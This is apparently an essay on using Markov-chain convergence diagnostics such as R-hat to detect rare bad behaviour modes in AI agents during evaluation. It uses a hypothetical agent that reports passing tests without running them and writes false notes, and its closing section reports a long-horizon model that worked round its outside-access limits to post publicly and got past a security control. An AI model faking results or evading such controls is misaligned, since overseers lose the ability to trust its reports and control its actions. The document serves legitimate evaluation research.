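*Old Habits Die Hard* applied a two-state chain to conversations. For each of three open models and six datasets, the researchers ran 100 conversations of 20 turns and recorded whether a behaviour such as refusal was present in each answer. The second eigenvalue of a two-state chain is easy to compute:

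λ₂ = Pr(present | present) + Pr(absent | absent) − 1

This value is zero if the previous answer makes no difference to the next and approaches one if the behaviour hardly ever changes. The researchers computed it for conversations in which each question resembled the one before, and again after shuffling the questions. In a separate test on Llama 3.1, they compared answers to the same question after different histories. The last column gives the result of the same formula for that test.

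| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

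The paper interprets the high values for refusal as the model being trapped by its history. But much of the effect could come from the questions, because a model with no memory would still refuse several times in a row if it received several similar harmful requests. The same-question test removes this influence, and the values for refusal are then far lower, although they come from one model and a selected set of questions. The Markov chain's state should include the topic, because leaving it out makes the model's behaviour look more persistent than it is.

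The labels also failed a test of whether each one depends only on the one before it. Answers two and three turns back still affected the next one, though less than the most recent answer did. The eigenvalues are therefore approximate even for these conversations. They ranged from −0.01 to 0.40 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only on hallucination and sycophancy.

Taken at face value, an eigenvalue of 0.57 implies a mixing time of about two turns, whereas the two-mode agent's eigenvalue is 0.99989. Conversations of 20 turns are long enough to measure persistence that fades within a few turns. But each model and dataset has at most 1,900 transitions, so a switch that happens on average once in 10,000 turns would have about an 83% chance of never appearing.

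### What a fit to short logs supports

A fitted chain can summarise the transitions in a log, show that a set of labels is inadequate, and predict behaviour over horizons where its predictions have been checked against longer held-out runs. It is much weaker evidence about the long run. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Giangreco and Caflisch warn that when simulations have not converged, the fitted model's stationary distribution, π, usually resembles the data used to fit it. In that case, π looks like a long-run prediction but mostly repeats the short-run frequencies.

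Coarse labels tend to make mixing look too fast. According to *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013), timescales estimated from grouped states are shorter than the true ones even with plenty of data. *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations* (2017) gives an example in which a poor grouping made the estimated timescales about ten times too short. These results concern molecular systems, which are usually reversible, so they may not carry over exactly to agents. Still, an evaluator should treat a fitted mixing time as more likely to be too low than too high. Guaranteeing a mixing time would require stronger methods than fitting.

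None of these checks helps detect a mode that is missing from the logs. If ten 200-step runs of the two-mode agent show only the good mode, as they probably would, the fitted chain has one state and predicts that the agent will always stay in it. The previous label adds no information, early and late transitions match exactly, and a held-out run of 2,000 steps has an 82% chance of confirming the prediction.

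## Comparing several runs with the Gelman-Rubin statistic

An evaluator can improve the odds of finding a missing mode by starting several runs in very different states and checking whether they end up behaving alike. This comparison needs only a numerical score for each step, not labels that form a Markov chain. *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (Gelman and Rubin, 1992) recommends that MCMC users run several independent sequences. *Gibbs Sampler Gives False Sense of Security* gives an example in which a single sequence is badly misleading. The Gelman-Rubin statistic, R-hat, grew out of this advice.

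### Within-run and between-run variance

Suppose an evaluator makes m runs of n steps each. Let x̄ⱼ be the mean score of run j, sⱼ² the variance of the scores within that run, and x̄ the mean over all runs. The within-run variance W is the average of the m variances, and the between-run variance B is the variance of the m means:

W = (1/m) Σⱼ sⱼ²

B = (1/(m − 1)) Σⱼ (x̄ⱼ − x̄)²

If every run has settled into the same distribution, there are two ways to estimate the variance of that distribution. W alone is usually too low, because a single run hasn't had time to visit everything. Adding B corrects for this, and overcorrects if the starting points were more widely spread than the long-run distribution. Both estimates approach the true variance as the runs get longer, so their ratio approaches 1. R-hat is the square root of that ratio:

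R-hat = √( ((n − 1)/n · W + B) / W ) = √( (n − 1)/n + B/W )

If four runs of 500 steps have a within-run variance of 0.01 and mean scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90, the variance of the means is 0.000067 and R-hat is √(0.998 + 0.0067), or about 1.002. If the last mean is 0.40 instead of 0.90, the variance of the means rises to 0.0626 and R-hat to √(0.998 + 6.26), or about 2.7.

The value of 2.7 shows that the runs differ, but not which of them resembles the long run. The fourth run may have reached the mode in which the agent will spend most of its deployment, and the other three may have been too short to reach it, so it isn't safe to dismiss the fourth as a fluke.

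### What the refinements repair

The original R-hat misses any change that all the runs share. If the score in each of four runs declines steadily from 1.0 to 0.8, with a total within-run variance of 0.01, all four means are 0.90 and R-hat is about 1, although the agent is getting worse throughout. Cutting each run in half and treating the halves as separate runs reveals the decline. The first halves average 0.95 and the second halves 0.85, which raises R-hat to about 1.17. Splitting also helps when one run rises and another falls, because their full-run means can be equal too.

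Extreme values cause another failure. Suppose the score is the time each step takes, and a typical step takes five seconds in three runs and ten in the fourth. If the agent once hangs for ten hours, that single step makes W so large that R-hat stays near 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, therefore replace each value with its rank r among all S values from all runs, and convert the rank to a point on the normal curve:

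z = Φ⁻¹( (r − 3/8) / (S − 1/4) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The ten-hour step is now only the highest of 2,000 ranks, and the difference between five and ten seconds becomes visible.

Runs can also have the same average but different spreads. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' simulations, one chain in four had only a third of the variance of the others, and the older R-hat failed to detect this in any of 1,000 repetitions. To fix this, they *fold* the values, replacing each with its distance from the overall median, and compute R-hat again. An agent that keeps repeating one safe, mediocre action would stand out in this version. They report the larger of the folded and unfolded R-hats.

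Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, show that this combination can still fail, for example when three runs follow an exponential distribution and the fourth a uniform one with the same mean and the same average distance from the median. Their local version converts each score into a yes-or-no question, "Is it at most x?", and computes R-hat on the answers. If Fⱼ(x) is the share of run j's scores that are at most x, then for settled runs

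R(x) = √( 1 + Σⱼ<ₖ (Fⱼ(x) − Fₖ(x))² / (m Σⱼ Fⱼ(x)(1 − Fⱼ(x))) )

The evaluator can compute R(x) for every x and take the largest value, or compute it only at the x that matters. Suppose three runs never score below 0.2 and a fourth does so on 10% of its steps. R(0.2) is then about 1.04, even if very good scores on other steps keep the fourth run's average the same as the others'. The local version is therefore the most useful one for safety, where the worst steps usually matter more than the average.

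Ranking, folding and localising make no difference to a pass-or-fail score, since it has only two values, but splitting still helps.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Gelman and Rubin's original cutoff was 1.1. The manual page *bayesstats grubin* for the statistics program Stata cites 1.2 from the literature and describes 1.1 as a stricter rule that analysts often use in practice. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2020) sampled 100 papers from 2017 that cited the original article. Of these, 43 used 1.1, 10 used a looser cutoff and 12 used the stricter 1.01.

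Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01, partly because R-hat can fall below 1.1 long before the chains have converged. The early steps may pull all the chains towards the centre of the distribution, and they spread out again only later. Agents could plausibly do something similar, if every run begins by reading the same documentation and the differences appear once the work starts. Their simulations also show how much each cutoff lets through:

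| Problem | Smallest that a cutoff of 1.1 catches | Smallest that 1.01 catches |
|---|---|---|
| All runs share a trend | Trend makes up 30% of the variance | 2% of the variance |
| One run has a different mean | Shift of one standard deviation | A third of a standard deviation |
| One run has a smaller spread (folded version) | Below a quarter of the others' standard deviation | Below three-quarters |

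Vats and Knudson's argument against 1.1 goes through the *effective sample size* (ESS), the number of independent draws that would give an average the same sampling variance as the dependent draws of a run. If ρₜ is the correlation between scores t steps apart, a settled run of n steps has

ESS = n / (1 + 2 Σₜ ρₜ)

For the two-mode agent, scored by its mode, ρₜ is 0.99989ᵗ. About 18,000 steps are therefore worth a single independent observation. Vats and Knudson show that for m runs with a combined effective sample size of ESS,

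R-hat ≈ √(1 + m/ESS)

A cutoff of 1.1 thus requires only about five effective observations per run, which is too few for a reliable average. A cutoff of 1.01 requires about 50. Estimating a mean with a 95% interval no wider than a tenth of the score's standard deviation takes 1,537 effective observations in total, which for three runs means an R-hat below 1.00098. In one of the paper's examples, cutoffs of 1.1 and 1.01 both stopped three chains after 50 steps, when the estimated distribution was still clearly wrong. The paper's own cutoff stopped them after 2,350 steps.

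By this standard, even the R-hat of 1.002 in the worked example is too high, because the cutoff for four runs would be 1.0013. The example's R-hat corresponds to roughly 600 effective observations, which would still estimate the mean score to within about 0.01, precise enough for most decisions about an agent. The figure of 600 is uncertain, because it depends on the variance of only four means. When Vats and Knudson ran five chains on a simple test process, the original R-hat met their cutoff almost immediately in some repetitions and after more than 30,000 steps in others. They get a steadier R-hat by estimating B from the averages of many blocks within the runs.

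Researchers disagree somewhat about how much R-hat's link to ESS explains. Vehtari and colleagues treat whether the chains mixed and whether the sample is large enough as separate questions, and ask for an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. In *Nested R̂*, Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) object that the link holds for chains that have already settled, so it reveals little about how well R-hat detects chains that have not. This objection is important for agents because a stricter cutoff protects an evaluator against an imprecise average, but much less against a mode that no run has visited.

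The same is true of ESS. The two-mode agent would need about 7.3 million steps to reach an ESS of 400. But if all the runs stay in the good mode, where successive scores may be almost independent, the ESS estimated from the logs could be in the thousands. Vehtari and colleagues warn that an ESS estimated from a single chain can be drastically too high when a distribution has separate modes. If the chains are stuck in different modes, their combined ESS estimate is close to the number of modes found, so an ESS of about two from thousands of steps is a sign that the chains may be stuck.

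### Choosing what to score

R-hat is computed for one score at a time, and runs that agree on one score may differ on another. The developers of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, warn users against monitoring only some of their quantities. They suggest monitoring, among other things, the log of the posterior density, which depends on all the parameters. Agents have no single number like this, so an evaluator should compare runs on several scores, such as the share of the agent's reports that match the logs, the number of tool calls per task and the size of the memory file. Only the scores that appear in the long-run claim also need a large ESS.

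Checking more scores raises the chance of a false alarm. According to Moins and colleagues, the statistic for four converged runs will exceed 1.01 at a given x about 4% of the time if their ESS is 400, and 57% of the time if it is 100. With ten unrelated scores at 4% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third.

Noisy scores can hide real differences between runs. In the example with means of 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.40, raising the within-run variance from 0.01 to 0.25 would reduce R-hat from 2.7 to 1.12. A pass-or-fail score has a variance of 0.25 when half the steps pass, so a graded score with less noise is usually better.

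The obvious score for a safety evaluation is a failure indicator, which is 1 when the agent does something forbidden and 0 otherwise. If no run contains a failure, every score is 0, both variances are 0, and R-hat is 0/0. This will be common, since four 500-step runs of the two-mode agent have an 82% chance of containing no bad step. According to *Rhat convergence diagnostic*, a help page for the posterior R package, the software returns NA ("not available") if the scores in any one run are all the same. It therefore returns NA both when all four runs are clean and when three are clean and the fourth fails at every step, which is the worst disagreement possible.

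It even returns NA when one run of the two-mode agent switches at step 300 and the others never switch, although the split formula would give about 2.2. A script that skips missing values would pass all three cases. The evaluator should count the failures directly and use R-hat on scores that vary in every run. Ideally, these scores would shift before a failure, as the number of tests the agent runs before reporting success might.

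Scores must also be comparable between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variance of benchmark results in much the same way as R-hat, using the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

If the groups were runs instead of tasks, this would be roughly 1 − 1/R-hat². But benchmark designers expect tasks to differ in difficulty, whereas under R-hat any lasting difference between runs counts as a failure to converge. If one run gets easy tasks and another gets hard ones, R-hat will stay high however long the runs continue. Every run should therefore get the same mix of tasks.

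*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports the ICC both with and without runs that finished without a genuine attempt at the task, for instance because the agent ran the wrong specialist model. Including these runs distorts the ICC, but removing them can also bias the estimate, since it selects runs by their outcome. An evaluator looking for hidden modes should be especially reluctant to remove them, because a mode in which the agent stops trying is one of those they want to find.

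### Choosing where to start

Margossian and colleagues show why the starting points matter by dividing the between-run variance into two parts:

B = Var over starts of E[run mean | start] + average over starts of Var[run mean | start]

They call the first part the *nonstationary variance*. It measures how much a run's average still depends on where the run began, and it vanishes once the starting points no longer affect the runs. The other part, the *persistent variance*, is ordinary noise from the finite length of the runs.

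If all the runs begin in the same state, the nonstationary variance is exactly zero from the first step, and R-hat can be close to 1 however far the runs are from settling. Vats and Knudson produced this kind of false agreement by starting five chains on the same peak of a two-peaked distribution. Margossian and colleagues also work through a case where the score drifts towards a long-run mean μ with variance σ². If the starts have mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², then after time T the bias is (μ₀ − μ)e⁻ᵀ, while the nonstationary variance, as a multiple of the variance among runs from one start, is

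σ₀² / (σ²(e²ᵀ − 1))

With varied starts, this ratio and the squared bias shrink at about the same rate, so a small ratio suggests a small bias. But if all the runs start from the same point, σ₀² is zero, so the ratio is zero however large the bias is. Margossian and colleagues prove that the further the average start is from the long-run mean, the more widely the starts must be spread for R-hat to be reliable.

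Evaluators can easily make this mistake, since a standard test harness starts every run in the same state. The runs may still look varied. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, and found that repeated attempts often diverge within the first few percent of their text. Success rates based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This variation is a good reason to repeat a test, but repeated runs from one starting state don't show what would happen from another.

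For MCMC, *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches* recommends drawing starting points from a distribution centred roughly on the target but wider than it. An evaluator has no target to centre on, so they need other ways to find varied starting states. They could copy memory files and half-finished projects from earlier deployments, or plant a false note or a broken test suite. They could also try long conversation histories, since *Old Habits Die Hard* shows that earlier answers influence later ones. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* similarly varied its starting words to check that the choice of words had not produced the result.

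If two of four 500-step runs of the two-mode agent start in the good mode and two in the bad mode, with mean scores of 0.90 and 0.40 respectively, R-hat is about 3. If all four started in the good mode, the bad mode would probably never appear. But to start runs in the bad mode, the evaluator must already have some idea of what that mode is and be able to put the agent in it.

Starting states can also be too extreme. If an agent could never reach a planted state in deployment, differences between runs from that state and runs from ordinary ones may be irrelevant. A high R-hat shows only that the starting state still matters at the test horizon, so it doesn't refute a claim that concerns only runs from a fresh start.

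### How many runs, and how long

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four runs, each long enough that its halves have an average ESS of at least 50. With a fixed budget of steps, the evaluator has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. Glynn (1995), in *Some New Results on the Initial Transient Problem*, proved that a few long runs are better in the limit of a large budget, provided the analyst does not discard the early steps. The reason is that every run starts with the same bias, and averaging over more runs does not remove it. For the two-mode agent, 100,000 steps from good starts would give these estimates of a long-run share of bad steps that is really 91%:

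| Runs | Steps per run | Expected share of bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 25,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 83% |

The single run comes closest, but it gives the evaluator no other run to compare it with. *The Efficiency of One Long Run Versus Independent Replications in Steady-State Simulation* examines several standard processes, including a model of a queue, and finds that a moderate number of runs is about as efficient as one long run. It rules out only large numbers of very short runs. Four runs of 25,000 steps would therefore be a reasonable use of this budget. The evaluator could discard the early steps when computing R-hat. Glynn and Heidelberger (1991), in *Analysis of Initial Transient Deletion for Replicated Steady-State Simulations*, show that the number of runs, their length and the discarded period must then grow at compatible rates for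 the confidence intervals to be reliable.

Sometimes short runs are all an evaluator has. The ordinary R-hat then has the opposite fault: it can stay high even when the runs have settled, because the persistent variance of a short run is large. In one of Margossian and colleagues' examples, 512 settled chains gave a precise answer after one further step each, yet R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000. Their *nested R-hat* groups the runs by starting point, with M independent runs from each start, and compares the averages of the groups. Averaging divides the persistent variance by M but leaves the nonstationary variance unchanged. If the evaluator uses a single score from each run, the cutoff is

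√(1 + 1/M + τ)

where τ is the nonstationary variance they are willing to tolerate, as a multiple of the variance within groups.

An evaluator with 400 short runs might use 16 starts with 25 runs each and score only the last step of each run. The cutoff would then be about 1.02. If eight of the starts put the two-mode agent in its bad mode and the other eight put it in its good mode, nested R-hat after 200 steps would be about 5. For 2,048 runs, Margossian and colleagues recommend between 8 and 256 starts. With only two starts, the groups can easily agree by chance. This design tests whether the runs still depend on where they started, but it doesn't correct the 1% in the table.

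### Finding groups of runs

With eight runs, a high R-hat could mean that the runs have split into two groups, that one run differs from the other seven, or that no two runs agree. In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) distinguish these cases by computing R-hat for every pair of runs. They draw each run as a point and connect two points if their R-hat is below a cutoff, by default 1.05. They then count the connected groups of at least two runs (K) and the runs connected to no other (I).

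| Result | Possible meaning |
|---|---|
| K = 1, I = 0 | All runs behave alike: they found one mode, or each explored every mode |
| K ≥ 2, I = 0 | Several modes, each found by at least two runs |
| I ≥ 1 | A mode that only one run found, or a run that has not settled |

In the example with means of 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.40, every pair among the first three runs has an R-hat below 1.01, and every pair that includes the fourth has one above 3.6. The graph has one group and one isolated run, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the fourth run reached a stable mode or was still changing. More runs would help. If there are two modes and each run is equally likely to land in either, the expected number of isolated runs is n(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.5 for four runs and 0.06 for eight. But each extra run may also independently fail to settle. If each run has a 5% chance of this, the chance of at least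 one isolated run is 34% with eight runs and 64% with twenty. Gu and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with different numbers of runs and different cutoffs to see whether K is stable.

Comparing the graphs of several scores can show whether a division between runs matters. When Gu and colleagues fitted a model of how a drug moves through the body, eight chains divided into groups of three and five on four of the parameters but agreed on all the others. The only difference was that the labels of two compartments were swapped, which did not affect the predicted drug concentrations. Similarly, two groups of agent runs might use different tools but produce equally good work. If the groups also differ in how often the agent's reports match the logs, the division is a safety problem.

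The number of runs in a group does not show how common that group's mode is in the long run. Gu and colleagues' chains split five to three between the two equal peaks of a test distribution. If an evaluator starts eight 500-step runs of the two-mode agent, four in each mode, there is about an 80% chance that none will switch. The graph would then show two groups of four, although in the long run the agent spends ten times as many steps in the bad mode as in the good one.

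## How a sampler can pass its checks without having converged

Comparing runs can show that they ended up in different modes, but not that they all missed the same one. In *false convergence*, runs look settled and agree with each other but have missed part of the long-run behaviour. Statisticians have often produced it on purpose, using targets whose shape they already knew, to see how wrong the runs were.

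### Chains that agreed on a wrong answer

Vats and Knudson used a target with two equally likely peaks, centred on 0 and 10. The density in the valley between them is about 28,000 times lower than at the first peak. They started five chains at the first peak, using small proposed moves with a variance of 1. After 4,100 steps, R-hat was below their own strict cutoff of 1.001625 for five chains, but none of the chains had reached the second peak. An analyst who stopped there would have estimated the mean as near 0, when it is 5.

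With the proposal variance raised to 10, the chains often crossed between the peaks. Even so, in two of 500 single-chain repetitions, the chain stayed at one peak throughout.

This failure is easy to produce by starting every chain on the same peak, but it also happened when Fearnhead and colleagues followed the usual advice to spread the starting points out. Their target had two equal components at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. They drew the starting points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 and twice ran three chains for 1,000 steps. No chain left the component it started in. The first time, one chain was in a different component from the other two, and R-hat detected the problem. The second time, all three happened to start in the same component, and R-hat fell towards values that pass both the 1.1 and 1.01 cutoffs.

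All three chains will end up in the same component a quarter of the time, because by symmetry each start is equally likely to lead to either one. With ten chains, it would happen about once in 500 attempts. But equal components are a favourable case. If only 1% of starts lead to some mode, four chains will all miss it 96% of the time, and an analyst would need 299 chains for a 95% chance of reaching it.

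Other diagnostics have the same weakness. Cowles and Carlin (1996), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics*, reviewed 13 of them and tried nine on a three-dimensional target with two equally likely modes. They started nine chains at points spaced from above the upper mode to below the lower one, and ran each for 1,000 steps. They then applied the diagnostics to five chains that covered both modes, and separately to the four with the highest starting points, which had all got stuck in the same mode.

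| Diagnostic | Five chains, both modes | Four chains, one mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gelman–Rubin: compares chains | 6.09 | 1.08 |
| Geweke: compares a chain's first tenth with its second half | Passes 1 of 5 | Passes 4 of 4 |
| Heidelberger–Welch: looks for a stationary stretch in one chain | Passes 1 of 5 | Passes 2 of 4 |

An R-hat of 1.08 would fail the stricter cutoff of 1.01, but Vats and Knudson's chains show that stuck chains will pass even a strict cutoff if they run longer. Johnson's method, which feeds the same random numbers to several chains and waits for them to merge, can also mislead. When the starting points surrounded both modes, the chains merged into two separate paths. When they surrounded only the lower mode, all the chains were on a single path after about 100 steps, which looks like convergence.

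Cowles and Carlin concluded that every method could miss the kind of failure it was designed to find, and that letting a machine decide when a sampler has converged is unsafe. The same warning applies to an evaluation pipeline that automatically approves an agent once its R-hat is low enough.

### Why a stuck run looks settled

A sampler can appear to have converged when it hasn't, which Geyer's chapter in the *Handbook of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* calls *pseudo-convergence*. This happens when the chain takes very long to get from one part of the state space to another. A much shorter run can settle into the long-run distribution restricted to the part where it started. The parts needn't be visible peaks. According to Geyer, some of the most alarming cases involve discrete states, where it isn't clear what a "mode" would be. An agent's state is also discrete, since it is made up of text and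 files.

The mathematical description of a process that has settled inside a mode is the *quasi-stationary distribution*. Binder, Lelièvre and Simpson (2014), in *A Generalized Parallel Replica Dynamics*, define it using the time T at which the process first leaves the mode. A distribution ν over the states in the mode is quasi-stationary if, for every set A of those states and every time t,

Pr(Xₜ ∈ A | T > t, X₀ drawn from ν) = ν(A)

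If a thousand copies of an agent all start in the good mode and leave it one by one, the distribution over all thousand keeps changing. But among the copies still in the good mode, the share in each state stays the same.

Two rates determine how misleading this is. If the process starts from ν, the chance that it is still in the mode at time t is e^(−λ₁t), where λ₁ is the rate of leaving. If it starts anywhere else in the mode, let μₜ be its distribution at time t, given that it has not left. This approaches ν at a rate that depends on a second eigenvalue λ₂:

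‖μₜ − ν‖ ≤ C · e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)t)

where C depends on the start. Settling therefore takes a time of the order of 1/(λ₂ − λ₁), and leaving takes 1/λ₁ on average. When settling is much faster than leaving, the process looks stationary for almost all of its stay. Binder and colleagues state these results for molecules moving in continuous time, but similar ones hold for chains with finitely many states.

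For example, suppose that in the good mode, the two-mode agent moves between editing code and testing it with probability 1/10 per step. Every run starts with editing. Among runs still in the good mode, the share that are testing approaches one half, and the gap shrinks by 20% each step. After 20 steps, it is about 0.6 percentage points. The first switch to the bad mode takes 10,000 steps on average, so a typical run looks settled for thousands of steps before it switches.

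Suppose an evaluator makes four runs of 1,000 steps and scores each step by whether the agent is testing. While the runs stay in the good mode, nine steps are worth about one independent observation. The effective sample size is therefore about 444 in total and 56 for each half of a run, and R-hat will typically be about 1.004. These values meet all of Vehtari and colleagues' recommendations. There is a 67% chance that no run has switched to the bad mode. So the runs will probably pass every check without having entered the bad mode, where the agent spends 91% of its time in the long run.

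Vats and Knudson's stricter standard of 1,537 effective observations would require about 13,800 steps, and the chance of missing the bad mode would fall to 25%, entirely because the runs are longer. If the agent switched with probability 1/100,000 per step instead of 1/10,000, the same 13,800 steps would miss the bad mode 87% of the time, and R-hat would look just as good.

Once the process has reached its quasi-stationary distribution in a mode, the time it has already spent there doesn't affect how much longer it will stay, so a long stable stretch doesn't mean that a switch is due, either. After 5,000 clean steps, the two-mode agent will still take another 10,000 steps, on average, to switch.

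Cowles and Carlin describe an early convergence test for MCMC, in which Gelfand and Smith drew the estimated distribution at two points a few iterations apart and accepted convergence if the curves differed by less than the width of a thick felt-tip pen. A sampler whose distribution changes slowly can pass this test while the distribution is still wrong. The two-mode agent would pass from the beginning, because its chance of being in the bad mode rises by at most 0.01 percentage points per step.

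### A method that needs local settling

In molecular simulation, this kind of local settling can be useful. A molecule may stay in one arrangement for so long that simulating its escape directly takes too much computation. In parallel replica dynamics, the researcher waits until the molecule has settled inside its current arrangement, starts N independent copies from the quasi-stationary distribution, and runs them until one escapes. Because escape times from that distribution are exponential, the first of N escapes comes N times sooner on average, and the researcher can multiply the elapsed time by N to get a realistic escape time.

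The method gives wrong escape times if the copies start too early, so the researcher has to know when the molecule has settled. Binder and colleagues use the Gelman-Rubin statistic for this. They run a group of copies, replace any that escapes with a duplicate of one that hasn't, and wait until the statistic is close enough to 1 for several measured quantities. (Their version omits the square root, so their 1.05 corresponds to an R-hat of about 1.025.)

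In one test, a particle took an average of 34.8 time units to escape from a two-dimensional well. With a cutoff of 1.05, the statistic indicated settling after an average of 5.1 units, and the resulting escape times were statistically indistinguishable from those of a direct simulation. A cutoff of 1.1 ended the wait after 2.4 units, and a cutoff of 1.2 ended it after 1.1 units. Both waits were too short and produced detectably wrong escape times.

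So the statistic worked as intended. A value near 1 correctly indicated that the particle had settled in one place, even though it would later leave. The same value from an agent's test runs is good evidence that the agent has settled into a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the agent will keep to it for 100,000 steps.

Binder and colleagues also show that the result depends heavily on what the analyst measures. They started 10,000 independent copies in the left-hand of two wells and tracked four quantities. By time 20, the statistic was below 1.1 for vertical position, energy and distance from the centre, although the sample was still completely inadequate. These three quantities are much the same in both wells. Only the horizontal position distinguished the wells, and its statistic stayed high. By time 500, 48% of the copies were in the right-hand well, but the statistic was still above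 1.1 at time 2,000, because each copy has to spend time in both wells before the copies' averages agree.

For the two-mode agent, the share of tests it reports as passed would be a poor choice. In its bad mode, the agent reports passes without running the tests, so this score might hardly change, or even improve. The number of tests it ran, as recorded in the log, would be a much better choice.

### One long run or several

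Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for basing all conclusions on a single long run. His later chapter in the *Handbook of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* explains that comparing several runs is reliable only if at least one starts in each region where a chain could get stuck. A user who knows nothing about the chain except its output cannot ensure this. Geyer calls the comparison "worse than useless" in that situation because it creates confidence in results that may be completely wrong.

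Geyer also objects that many short runs use up the time that one run would need to escape. The chapter reports that people who have used MCMC on complicated problems have stories of samplers that seemed to be converging until, after weeks, they reached a new region and the results changed radically. Someone who thought hundreds of runs necessary could not have let each one continue for weeks. Geyer's minimum is an overnight run, which for many samplers means millions or billions of steps.

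The theorems behind the diagnostics typically show that a converged chain will probably pass. They don't answer the objection, because a user needs theorems showing that a stuck chain will probably fail, and Geyer points out that those rest on conditions nobody can check. The one exception is perfect sampling, which produces independent draws from the exact stationary distribution but requires detailed knowledge of how the chain moves.

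*Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches* replies that a single sequence provides no estimate of the variance between sequences, so tests such as Geweke's are generally unreliable. Cowles and Carlin's results partly support both sides. Chains started around both modes produced an R-hat of 6.09, a warning sign that a single chain could not have produced. But the four chains in one mode passed, as Geyer would predict. Cowles and Carlin recommend a compromise of three to five chains from widely spread starts, with several diagnostics.

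For agents, the better choice depends on how the agent enters the mode that the evaluator might miss. Long runs are better for catching the two-stage agent, which writes a false note and starts faking test results some time later. Another agent might settle on a bad plan in the first few steps of 10% of its runs and never reconsider. A single run of that agent, however long, has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The table shows the chance of seeing each failure at least once in 100,000 steps.

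| Runs | Steps per run | Agent with a false note | Agent with a bad early plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 99.995% | 10% |
| 30 | about 3,300 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 500 | 200 | about 60% | Over 99.99% |

Thirty medium-length runs do well on both, because 3,300 steps is usually long enough for a note to cause harm once the agent has written it. An evaluator couldn't know this in advance, since the delay between the note and the harm might be 50,000 steps instead of 1,000. For the original two-mode agent, dividing the steps into runs doesn't change the chance of seeing a switch, because every step in the good mode carries the same risk.

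Running a sampler for longer may not be enough either. At the pace reported for Kimi K2.6, an overnight agent run would be about 4,000 steps, which gives the two-mode agent only a 33% chance of switching. Even billions of steps may be too few. In *Another Conversation with Persi Diaconis* (Aldous, 2013), the mathematician Persi Diaconis describes the problem of placing hard discs at random in a box without overlap, for which physicists invented the Metropolis algorithm. After 60 years of simulations, he knows of nobody who has come close to the stationary distribution when the discs are tightly packed, although people still publish numbers from the runs. Aldous rightly objects that failing to converge is different from lacking a proof of convergence, but an evaluator with neither a proof nor a known answer can't tell which is the case.

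Diaconis suggests testing the diagnostics on Markov chains that mathematicians understand completely, and says he has tried for 20 years to get a graduate student to do it, without success. Evaluators could run a similar test with little effort by simulating an agent with a known bad mode, applying their whole procedure to it a thousand times, and counting how often it passes.

### Signs of a missed mode, and better starts

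Some patterns in the logs should make an evaluator suspicious:

- The running average of a score changes abruptly after a long flat stretch, or R-hat rises again as the runs get longer.
- R-hat stays high for one score after it has fallen for all the others, as it did for horizontal position in the two wells.
- Two batches of runs each look settled but give different answers. In Fearnhead and colleagues' example, one batch of three chains might agree on −2 and the next on 2.
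- The estimated correlation between steps lasts longer when the evaluator uses the whole run than when they use only the first half. Geyer notes that such estimates are informative only if the run is already long enough, so one that keeps growing is a bad sign.

A high R-hat may mean that the chains are in different modes or that they are all moving slowly through the same one. Cowles and Carlin therefore print the correlation between successive steps next to R-hat. A low correlation makes separate modes a more likely explanation.

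None of these signs will appear if every run stays in the good mode, so the choice of starting states matters more than the choice of diagnostic.

Cowles and Carlin advise learning as much as possible about the target before sampling, for instance by using an optimisation method to look for its modes. The equivalent for an agent is to search for bad behaviour before running ordinary tests. Testers could try to provoke it by any means, save the memory and files at that point, and start an ordinary run from them. If the agent is still misbehaving hundreds of steps later, they have found a mode that ordinary tests could easily miss. To decide which of these states to keep, testers can use Geyer's rule that a good starting point is any state one would be content to have in the sample. For an agent, that means any state it could plausibly reach in deployment.

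Geyer also recommends starting each run where the last one ended. Most test harnesses instead reset the agent after every task. Over ten 200-step tasks, the chance of seeing the agent with the false note fake a result falls from 10.5% to 1.8% if it is reset after each task.

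## Agent failures that appeared only in longer runs

Real agents have also passed their tests and then failed in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, it took unwanted actions that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

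In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark required a public post on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way round the restrictions on its outside access, found one, and posted publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model got round a security control through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on its own.

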